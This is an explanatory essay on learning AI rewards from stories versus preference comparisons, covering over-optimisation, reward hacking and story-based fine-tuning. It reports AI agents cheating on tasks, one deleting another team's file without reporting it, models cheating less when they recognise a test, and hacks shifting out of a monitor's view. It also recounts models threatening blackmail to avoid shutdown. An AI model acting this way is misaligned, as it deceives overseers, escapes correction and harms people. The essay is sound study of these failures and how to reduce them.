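The best argument for preference judgements is that raters can respond to what the robot has just done. Story authors can't warn against a trick that no person would think of. For example, someone writing about tennis wouldn't warn players against hitting the ball back and forth forever, because no human player would want to.

Christiano and colleagues saw this behaviour in Pong, a simple video game resembling table tennis. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. The early clips had shown only part of what mattered, and the reward model was unreliable on the behaviour the agent developed later. A program generated the labels in this test from the game's true reward, so human error can't explain the failure.

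In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, so the reward model could learn from the agent's new behaviour. The advantage over stories therefore comes from continuing to ask people. A fixed collection of comparisons, such as one downloaded from the web, can't be updated when the agent finds a new trick, and neither can a fixed collection of stories.

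But raters have to recognise the mistake. In a two-second clip, an endless rally looks like good play, and a robot leaving a pharmacy with medicine looks much the same whether or not it has paid.

### Rare events and reasons

Stories are most useful for situations that a robot seldom meets. Suppose a customer collapses on one errand in 10,000. If raters see clips from 1,000 errands, the chance that at least one of them includes a collapse is about 10 per cent. Writers often describe emergencies, and they can do so before any robot has handled one badly.

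A designer could stage a collapse and ask raters about it. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people in an unfamiliar situation often construct a preference on the spot, and that preference may change with the wording of the question. Christiano and colleagues' contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. A novelist may have spent weeks considering what a bystander owes a stranger, though part of that effort went into making the scene exciting.

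Stories can also give reasons. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, note that a rater may weigh correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, but the model receives only the final choice. They trained ten language models on a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic. None of the models reached 0.74 at telling the chosen answer from the rejected one, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding information about length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt raised the best result to 0.84. This suggests the comparisons contain patterns the models had trouble extracting from the text alone.

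If a rater prefers a clip in which the robot lets a man go ahead of it in a queue, the robot can't tell whether the rater preferred the clip because the man was there first, was ill or was taller. A story can include the reason, such as that he was struggling to breathe. That reason also applies to other sick customers, but not to every man who joins the queue.

### Cost and whose judgement counts

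For a narrow task, stories and preference judgements cost about the same. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Li paid roughly $36 to $80 for the stories behind one plot graph. At larger scales the costs diverge, because designers can reuse existing text for many systems at little extra cost, whereas people have to keep making comparisons as the policy changes. Designers still have to ground the text for each system, though, which adds to its cost.

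The preferences used to train InstructGPT came mostly from English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia. Most comparisons had only one labeller each, to save money. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model with a specific group's preferences rather than with human values in general, and that the researchers' instructions and customers' prompts influenced those preferences.

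A library draws on far more people than a panel of 40 contractors, but neither is a fair sample. Preference judgements are easier to make representative, if a developer is willing to pay. The developer can hire raters from missing groups and give more weight to the people a decision affects, whereas nobody can add old books that those groups never wrote.

### Critiques, reactions and votes

Written critiques, in which people explain what is wrong with an answer, fall between stories and bare comparisons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, use critiques to train judges that explain their choices. In one example, a judge picks the better of two answers about the French Revolution, but does so because that answer is better structured. The human critic preferred it because the other answer contained historical mistakes. A judge trained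 only to make the right choice would earn full reward for this choice and might learn to value structure.

When two leading models chose correctly, their critiques failed to match a person's in 26 per cent of cases for one model and 34 per cent for the other. Some of those critiques may still have been sound. Wang and colleagues' training method gives a judge no reward for a wrong choice, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if its main criticisms resemble the human ones. Judges trained this way did better than judges trained on choices alone. A language model decided whether critiques matched, and it was right in 86 per cent of a hand-checked sample of only 49 examples. Because human critiques are expensive, Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus where there was no human critique.

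Users' reactions are easy to collect because they are already in chat logs. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined what people typed after receiving an answer. About 82 per cent of messages expressed no opinion of the answer, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent positive. A language model sorted and filtered the reactions, leaving 186,000 examples for training reward models.

The larger of these reward models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86 per cent on RewardBench, below the 93 per cent of a conventional reward model of similar size. On a harder test, meant to catch models that rely on length and style, it scored 70 per cent, while the best conventional model in the comparison scored 63. Peng and colleagues suggest that it did better on this test because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. A user who tries a recipe or runs code learns whether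 it works, which a paid rater may never find out.

But users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such complaints and correct their labels, 572 in all, or about 0.3 per cent of the data. Without these corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring justified refusals fell from 90 to 29 per cent, while its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72 to 97 per cent. A few hundred labels, based on another language model's judgement rather than users', thus largely determined the model's balance between caution and helpfulness.

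Forum posts with reader votes can combine a narrative with a judgement. The Reddit posts in the ETHICS collection give a learner the writer's own account of an act and the readers' verdict on it. However, the writer tells only one side, and the voters are only the people who visit that forum. Its Reddit posts are also limited to those with near-unanimous verdicts, so most of the cases are easy.

Ordinary upvotes are harder to interpret, because a reply can get votes for being useful or funny, or because it was posted early enough for many readers to see. A designer can partly allow for timing by counting a reply as preferred only if it was posted later than another and still got more votes, but this doesn't correct for humour. If people are equally likely to upvote a witty reply whether or not they agree with its advice, the vote gives no evidence about the conduct it recommends.

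### Starting with text and correcting it with comparisons

The inference above suggests combining the two sources by using text to set the starting probabilities and comparisons to correct them. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the best kind of feedback early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and that comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. Stories might serve the same purpose as demonstrations, since both present a whole course of action, but the simulations didn't include stories.

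Some comparisons teach the learner more than others. Comparing clips of a quick trip and a slow one, both to an empty shop, would teach it nothing about queues, because the quick trip is better under both hypotheses. The clip with the slow pharmacist is useful because the hypotheses make different predictions about it. Jeon and colleagues give a formula for choosing the kind of feedback expected to be most informative, which can account for how much of people's time each kind takes.

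If a designer trusts the stories too much, preference judgements take longer to correct the mistake. Suppose only speed matters, but ten stories have raised the odds in favour of taking turns to 59,000 to 1. People then choose at random between the robot that waits and the robot that pushes in. Each choice of the waiting robot multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each choice of the other divides them by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. On average, it takes about 50 comparisons to bring the odds back to even. If the designer had suspected that the stories shared a source and counted the ten as two, the odds would have started at 9 to 1 and about 10 comparisons would have been enough.

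Comparisons also can't lead a learner to a hypothesis outside the set it considers. If people dislike a robot because it stands too close to them, a learner that models only speed and turn-taking will explain their choices badly, no matter how many comparisons it receives. A neural network can represent many more possibilities than these two, but it is still limited by its inputs.

Preference comparisons can also make a reward function learned from stories worse. If raters prefer a robot that praises them, their comparisons will weaken whatever the learner has read about insincere flatterers. When comparisons overturn something that the stories strongly supported, the designer should look at the clips before deciding which source to believe.

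Real systems already train on text first and then on comparisons, although they don't calculate the probabilities explicitly. Fan and colleagues' reward model gained more from preference data when it had first trained on web text. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to make reward models built on two different language models similar. This suggests that what a model learns from its text training can be much harder to correct than what it would learn from ten stories about a queue.

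### The lack of direct tests

None of the experiments described so far compares an agent trained on stories with one trained on preference comparisons for the same task and at the same cost. The tests of Quixote and *Story Shaping* didn't include an agent trained on preference comparisons. Fan and colleagues compared raw text with supervised reward models, but their text was mathematical web pages rather than stories.

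Research on preferences has a similar gap. Because of the cost, OpenAI did not test whether spending a similar amount on high-quality demonstrations would have produced equally good summaries.

A fair test could give three copies of a pharmacy robot the same budget and train one on stories, one on comparisons, and one on stories and then comparisons. People who had supplied none of the training data would judge the robots on ordinary errands and staged emergencies. They would need to see whole errands, including whether the robot had paid, rather than two-second clips. The stories' budget should include the cost of linking words to actions, since that cost kept Quixote small.

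## How rewards learned from text go wrong when optimised

A pharmacy robot trained on a reward learned from text might steal the medicine for any of four reasons. The reason matters because a fix for one often doesn't work for the others.

### Four reasons why a robot might steal

The reward may have the wrong target. A reward model trained on raw documents gives high scores to what writers tend to write, so one trained on crime fiction, where an unguarded counter often leads to a theft, would score theft highly. Hand-crafted rewards can also have the wrong target, as the score in the boat race did, and so can rewards learned from preference comparisons, because raters sometimes choose flattery.

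The reward may be based on too little information. For example, the robot's log is the same whether or not the robot has paid. A rater who sees only a two-second clip has the same problem, and the hand-crafted reward for stacking Lego blocks did not account for where the red block was.

The reward may be right in most cases but badly wrong in a few that the policy finds. Suppose the robot writes its own log and a language model judges it. The judge penalises theft unless the entry ends "as agreed with the pharmacist", a phrase that in ordinary text nearly always accompanies an honest transaction. A robot that tries thousands of wordings will eventually find that phrase. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors in preference-trained reward models to noisy labels and to shortcuts that neural networks learn,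 such as relying on length, phrasing and style. In hand-crafted rewards, the equivalent is a bug or a software quirk, such as NetHack counting a hallucination as finding the oracle. A policy can also learn about a reward model's weak points before encountering them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately taught a language model about exploitable errors in reward models and then trained it to exploit them.

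Finally, the reward may be correct and the policy may still learn a different goal. Suppose every exemplar story has a pharmacist behind the counter, so the designer puts one in every training run. A robot that has learned to pay for medicine will then behave the same way, and earn the same rewards, as one that has learned to pay only when somebody is watching. They differ only when the counter is unattended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a real example, a game in which the agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. This can happen with a reward from any source.

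### When the score rises and quality falls

Exploitable errors are a major cause of over-optimisation. Measuring how far true quality falls behind the learned score is expensive, because people have to keep judging the policy's outputs as it changes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained other reward models on most of them, and optimised policies against the new models' scores. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising.

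Gao and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved from the original policy using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability of producing an output to the original's, averaged over the new policy's outputs. An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. For best-of-N selection, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

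If d is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N selection: gold reward = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-N selection peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would require roughly 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

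Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave a higher gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. This is weak evidence against the worry that stronger learners find loopholes that weaker ones miss, because it comes from only two policy sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation.

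Random error explains only part of over-optimisation. Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed and equally variable. Answers that score 4 points above average will then be, on average, only 2 points above average in true quality, because selecting high scores also selects positive errors. True quality still rises with the score, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, this kind of error can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss. When true quality falls as the score rises, something else must be the cause, such as errors that are larger for unusual answers.

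Removing the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. Correcting those methods for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### How much a set of comparisons can buy

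Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is the amount by which the trained policy's average true reward exceeds the original policy's. The other symbols are:

- σ, the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers, which is large if answers differ greatly in quality
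- K, the largest KL divergence from the original policy that training allows
- M, the number of comparisons
- p, the chance that any given answer is a suitable candidate for the prompt in question, which is small if comparisons made for one prompt rarely help with another

With M = 100,000 and p = 0.01, 2pM is 2,000 and log 2,001 is about 7.6. The square root of 2 × 7.6 is 3.9, so the gain can't exceed 3.9σ, however large K is. Raising K above 7.6 gives the policy more room to exploit errors without raising this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 4.5σ. If K were only 2, the limit would be 2σ and extra comparisons wouldn't raise it.

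The part of the limit that depends on data follows from the number of answers compared. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one that wasn't compared gains nothing on average. The learner can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution averages at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the average gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Training the reward model better on the same comparisons cannot raise this limit.

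Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain grows with M, again using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest of these models, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in this gain and one based on log M for 99.0 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. This is strong evidence for steeply diminishing returns but much weaker evidence for the square root. The square root fitted significantly better with larger reward models and error-free labels. They left tests with human preferences and full policy training to future work.

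### Comparisons made from documents

Reward-based scaling can produce comparisons from documents at almost no cost, but a designer hoping to raise the limit by making M very large would first need to check the formula's assumptions.

Most importantly, Aouad and colleagues' model assumes that an answer wins a comparison because its true reward is higher, apart from some noise. When a program makes comparisons from documents, it labels the real continuation as the winner whether or not it is better. If what people write about a situation is unrelated to what is right, the true gain will be zero for any number of comparisons. The formula still holds, because zero is below its limit, but it doesn't help predict the gain.

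Document comparisons also reuse the same texts. Fan and colleagues made roughly 220,000 comparisons from about 7,000 chunks. With p = 0.01 and M = 220,000, the formula gives a limit of 4.1σ. However, the argument behind the formula depends on the number of different answers, which 2M overstates when texts are reused. Counting 7,000 continuations instead gives √(2 × log 71), or 2.9σ.

The model treats the true rewards of different answers as independent. But continuations from the same page share an author and a subject, so the quality of one is evidence about the others. A reward model can also learn a general feature, such as politeness, and apply it to texts that were never compared. The true gain could then exceed the limit. The model also assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which suits small differences in quality better than an errand that usually goes well but very occasionally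 ends in disaster.

The designer must also choose the pairs without any information about their rewards. Cutting documents at arbitrary points probably comes close to meeting this condition. Li and colleagues' altered captions don't meet it, because the program that alters them is designed to make one caption in each pair worse. The last assumption is that each answer has a single true reward that doesn't depend on the prompt. This can be false, since handing over a box of medicine is generous in a plague town but dangerous if the medicine was prescribed for somebody else.

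### Why stories can't rule out hacking

A 2022 result by Joar Skalse and others, summarised by Aouad and colleagues, makes it very unlikely that even a large number of good stories would produce a reward with no loopholes. A learned reward is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This is possible only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

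That is much harder than ranking actions correctly. Suppose a robot can do three things:

| Conduct | True reward | Reward learned from stories |
|---|---|---|
| Waits and pays | 10 | 10 |
| Pushes in and pays | 6 | 9 |
| Steals | 0 | 0 |

The learned reward ranks all three behaviours correctly, but it can still misrank policies that mix them. A robot that waits and pays on 80 per cent of its errands and steals on the rest averages 8 points on both measures. A robot that always pushes in averages 9 points of learned reward and 6 of true reward. If training moves the robot from the first policy to the second, the learned reward rises by 1 and the true reward falls by 2. To prevent this, the learned reward would also have to get the relative sizes of the gaps between behaviours right.

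Stories seldom contain that information. A writer can make clear that stealing is worse than pushing in, but not that the gap between stealing and waiting is exactly two and a half times the gap between pushing in and waiting. The Bradley–Terry formula can estimate these gaps from preference comparisons, but not exactly. Stories therefore can't avoid misspecification in this strict sense, and neither can preference comparisons or hand-crafted rewards.

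The result shows only that a harmful change exists among all possible policies. Training may never make that change, and the harm may be slight. In the example, always waiting and paying earns both the highest learned reward and the highest true reward, so the robot ends up behaving well if training reaches that policy. If the robot had to choose one kind of conduct and stick to it, the learned reward would be safe throughout training. Better stories can still help by bringing the gaps in the learned reward closer to those in the true reward, making harmful changes rarer and less serious.

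### How often agents cheat now

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheat when working as agents on ordinary tasks. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

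| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. Faisal reports a margin of error of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of models with similar scores is unreliable, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

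These figures measure how finished agents behave, whatever rewards their developers used in training, so they don't measure how often rewards learned from text have loopholes.

Measured cheating rates may also be too low. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a coding environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. An agent that cheats less when it knows it is being tested is like the robot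 that pays only when a pharmacist is watching. The post describes its results as very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

### Whether cheating spreads

Some recent experiments suggest that learning to exploit a loophole teaches a model more than that one trick, so developers may not be able to deal with loopholes one at a time.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far models do what they believe a grader rewards when somebody else wants the opposite. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on model-written documents in the format of ordinary text, such as news articles and textbooks. They trained one copy of a model on documents implying that graders reward a certain coding style and that somebody else, such as users, prefers the alternative. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. The "grader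 gap" is the difference between how often the two copies use the style, so if the first used it in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap would be 60 points. Training both copies matters because a model might adopt a style simply from having read about it.

Redwood Research had trained an open model to hack rewards. For one coding style, its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second, weaker reward hacker. Training in reward hacking can therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general, but because coding style is harmless, this result doesn't show that it makes the model dishonest.

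Højmark and colleagues tested honesty separately, on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The documents now implied either that graders reward finishing a task at all costs or that they reward honestly admitting failure. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish without it. In another, it faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Which documents the model had trained on made little difference to the early version's behaviour but strongly affected the late version's honesty. The result shows that honest behaviour can depend on what a model thinks will earn a reward. It can't show that learning to hack causes dishonesty, because the reinforcement learning aimed at general capability, not hacking.

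The increase over training may not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase. This was one person's course project on one model, but it suggests the increase depends on the model or how its developers train it.

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents could read a record of their teammates' work. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had previously seen only an empty record. The cheating that carried over to new tasks was the same kind of misconduct.

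Most of Vaid's agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. This may be the most worrying result for anyone hoping to teach conduct through text, since a story in which a thief is caught could likewise teach an agent to steal.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the policy's KL divergence from the original policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. With or without it, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. They caution that other training settings might give a different result. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests how much movement to allow. K should grow roughly in line with log(pM), which is about 7 in the example with 100,000 comparisons.

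A limit like this is most useful against errors that lie far from the policy's usual outputs. It helps less when the target itself is wrong, because even a small move in the wrong direction is a mistake. When Fan and colleagues selected answers without the score penalty, the results deteriorated even though they chose among at most 32 answers, a divergence of only about 2.5.

Conduct can change a lot even when the divergence is small. Suppose the original policy steals on one errand in 100. A policy that steals every time has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from the original, which is within a limit of 7. The limit would be more effective against conduct that the original policy almost never shows. If the original stole on one errand in 10,000, the divergence would be about 9.2, which is over the limit.

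### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models whose scores the designer combines. It works because the models often make different errors. Suppose three models score an honest log entry at 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, and score a theft described "as agreed with the pharmacist" at 6.0, 0.9 and 0.6. The average favours the theft, by 2.5 to 2.0, because one model is badly wrong. Using the lowest score instead favours the honest entry, by 1.8 to 0.6.

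Duan and colleagues say the main drawback of using several large models is the computation needed to train and run them. They instead use a single model that represents each answer by a small number of features and treats both the features and their weights as uncertain. The model pushes most of the weights towards zero, so incidental features such as length should count for less. They report that this substantially reduces over-optimisation.

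Neither approach helps with an error that every model shares. Three reward models trained on the same crime novels will all reward theft, and three judges given the same incomplete log will all miss the unpaid bill. An ensemble drawn from different corpora and different base models should share fewer errors, but it would be harder to interpret when its members' scores differ because of values rather than mistakes.

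### Adding explicit prohibitions

A designer can keep the learned reward and add a few rules by hand, such as deducting 100 points whenever medicine leaves the shop without a payment on the till record. This rule would correct a reward model that favours theft, and it supplies the fact missing from the log. Such rules suit serious acts that a designer can define precisely and detect reliably. The learned reward can then cover queueing, politeness and everything else that is hard to list.

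The rules still cover only what the designer has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) presents a benchmark for studying this problem when the rules are in an agent's prompt. It plants detectable loopholes in coding and other computer tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, to test whether warnings also prevent hacks they don't mention.

Enforcing a rule during training can also backfire. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. A check against till records is harder to evade than a language model reading a log, but a robot might still learn to pay for plasters and leave with the antibiotics.

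Hu and colleagues propose a different use for the monitor. When it flags a hack, training stores what the model learns from that attempt in a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments, this could prevent even hacks the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

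### Asking again about the policy's own behaviour

Fresh comparisons let people judge what the policy has newly learned to do. They stopped the endless rallies in Pong, and they can correct a reward with the wrong target if the raters want the right thing. They may also avoid part of Aouad and colleagues' limit. In that model, an answer that nobody has compared is worth only as much as an average answer. An improved policy gives better answers on average, so another round of comparisons starts from a higher average. Aouad and colleagues leave comparisons chosen based on earlier results to future work.

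Raters need both the video and the till record to spot a theft. If a pharmacist is present in every test, they will never catch a robot that steals only from unattended counters. Testers would have to stage an errand with nobody behind the counter, and the robot would have to treat it as an ordinary errand.

Existing documents can't provide comparisons of new behaviour. A language model can judge that behaviour cheaply, but Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. If the judge and the reward model come from the same base model, they may well make the same mistake, and the judge's verdicts would then reinforce it. A pharmacy with little money for human raters would do best to show them the errands where the judge's verdict conflicts with the till records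 or the stock count.

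## Training on stories directly, without a reward

When the agent is a language model, a developer can leave out the reward and train the model on the stories themselves. The model learns to predict each next token of a story, such as one about an AI that behaves well under pressure, just as it learned to predict web pages in pretraining. The aim is to change its pretraining prior, the expectations about behaviour that it learned from the pretraining text.

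### How predicting a story changes conduct

Suppose a story contains the sentence "Nobody was behind the counter, so the robot left the money by the till". Given the first half, the model assigns the second half a probability of 0.2. The loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.6, and training lowers it by making that ending more probable. If the robot in the story had run off with the medicine, training would have made theft more probable, even if the author disapproved. The developer therefore needs stories that depict only behavior they endorse, or that include a character's reasons for resisting temptation.

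When a language model acts as an agent, its next action likewise continues a text, which consists of its instructions and a record of events. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a common hypothesis about how the model chooses that action. The hypothesis is that a model learns to imitate many personas (speakers with lasting traits and values) during pretraining, because recognising the speaker makes the next words easier to predict. Later training would then form the assistant from these personas.

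For example, suppose a model has learned two kinds of AI character. A schemer would resort to blackmail 80 per cent of the time and a helper 1 per cent of the time, and helpers outnumber schemers by four to one. The model then gets a prompt in which an AI is about to be shut down and discovers a secret about the person responsible. If such details are four times as common in stories about schemers, the odds become even, and the probability of blackmail is

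0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.405

If extra stories raise the ratio of helpers to schemers to 16 to one, the same prompt leaves the odds at four to one in favour of a helper, and the probability of blackmail is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.168

In the formula behind POLAR, reinforcement learning multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/β). Training on stories changes the original probability, while a reward changes the multiplier. In a situation unlike anything in reinforcement learning, the multiplier may be about the same for every action, so the model's behavior depends mostly on the original probabilities. If reinforcement learning did cover the situation, a large difference in reward can outweigh almost any difference in the original probabilities.

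### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests that gave AI models a reason to do something seriously wrong. In one, the AI reads a company's emails, which reveal that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the AI down. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar, later case outside a test, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software library after he rejected the agent's code.

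Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally encouraged it, the model might have generalised badly from other training, or the safety training might have had gaps that let the model revert to its pretraining prior. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training at the time was ordinary chat, whereas the tests gave the model tools and a job. On this account, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI character to do.

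In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although the rate was still high with its own name. This fits the diagnosis, because safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves but not how other AIs do. The result doesn't show where the model's expectations about other AIs came from, but Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction is the most likely source.

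### Stories about a well-behaved AI

To change those expectations, Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, the method Højmark and colleagues used to change what models believe about graders. They took a model that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for its models. They then trained it on a small, general set of chats so that it could hold a conversation. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model that had the chat training but no stories, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests.

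The comparison model was not trained on any other text in place of the stories, so some of the improvement could come from training on more text about AI and ethics, regardless of what the characters did.

A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, portrayed what Kutasov and colleagues call good "mental health". The AI in these stories sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes its thoughts. Many of the stories are simply about a hard conversation with a user. Adding the stories to a collection of other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. For example, a rate of 30 per cent would fall to between 10 and 23 per cent.

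Riedl and Harrison hoped to learn unwritten values from a culture's own stories. Anthropic instead started with written values and had language models write stories to convey them. Its results are therefore evidence that a model can learn a developer's principles from stories, but they don't show that a society's own stories contain good principles.

The method also uses some scoring, but of training documents rather than the model's behaviour. For one large collection, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes and drafted documents for each. A fresh copy of Claude rewrote every draft. A final step used a language model to score the results for consistency with the constitution and discarded the worst. The new model couldn't learn to fool the scoring model, because scoring ended before training began.

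### Showing the action and giving the reason

Kutasov and colleagues first tried a more direct remedy. They wrote thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, collected responses in which Claude resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate those responses. Training on about 10,000 of these demonstrations (30 million tokens) lowered the model's average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent.

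They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about an AI agent's role and be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training, so the model saw only the responses. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice instead of ignoring the temptation. The best version of the instruction lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1 per cent.

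Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from actions alone. The "reasons" here are explanations written for the user, not the private reasoning that some models produce first. The gap between 15 and 3 per cent is large, although they used the same tests to pick the best of several instructions, which inflates the gap a little. The instructions may also have changed more than the amount of reasoning, since some told Claude to favour established rules or defer to people.

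In an even more efficient set of examples, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem, such as whether to get round a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude gave considered advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misconduct, so it hadn't just learned to pass the three tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the final step, having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent.

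Improvements from rewards can also carry over to new situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found that the models also improved outside the subjects they were trained on.

### The constitution and later reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on a large collection of these documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens. The 19 per cent can't be compared with the 3 per cent from demonstrations, because the two experiments used different starting models and different sets of tests.

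The documents taught the constitution better than chats with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this is because models are used to learning facts from documents, while chat training mostly teaches them how to use those facts. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But they still gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so a model can evidently learn how a character called Claude behaves without fully identifying as that character.

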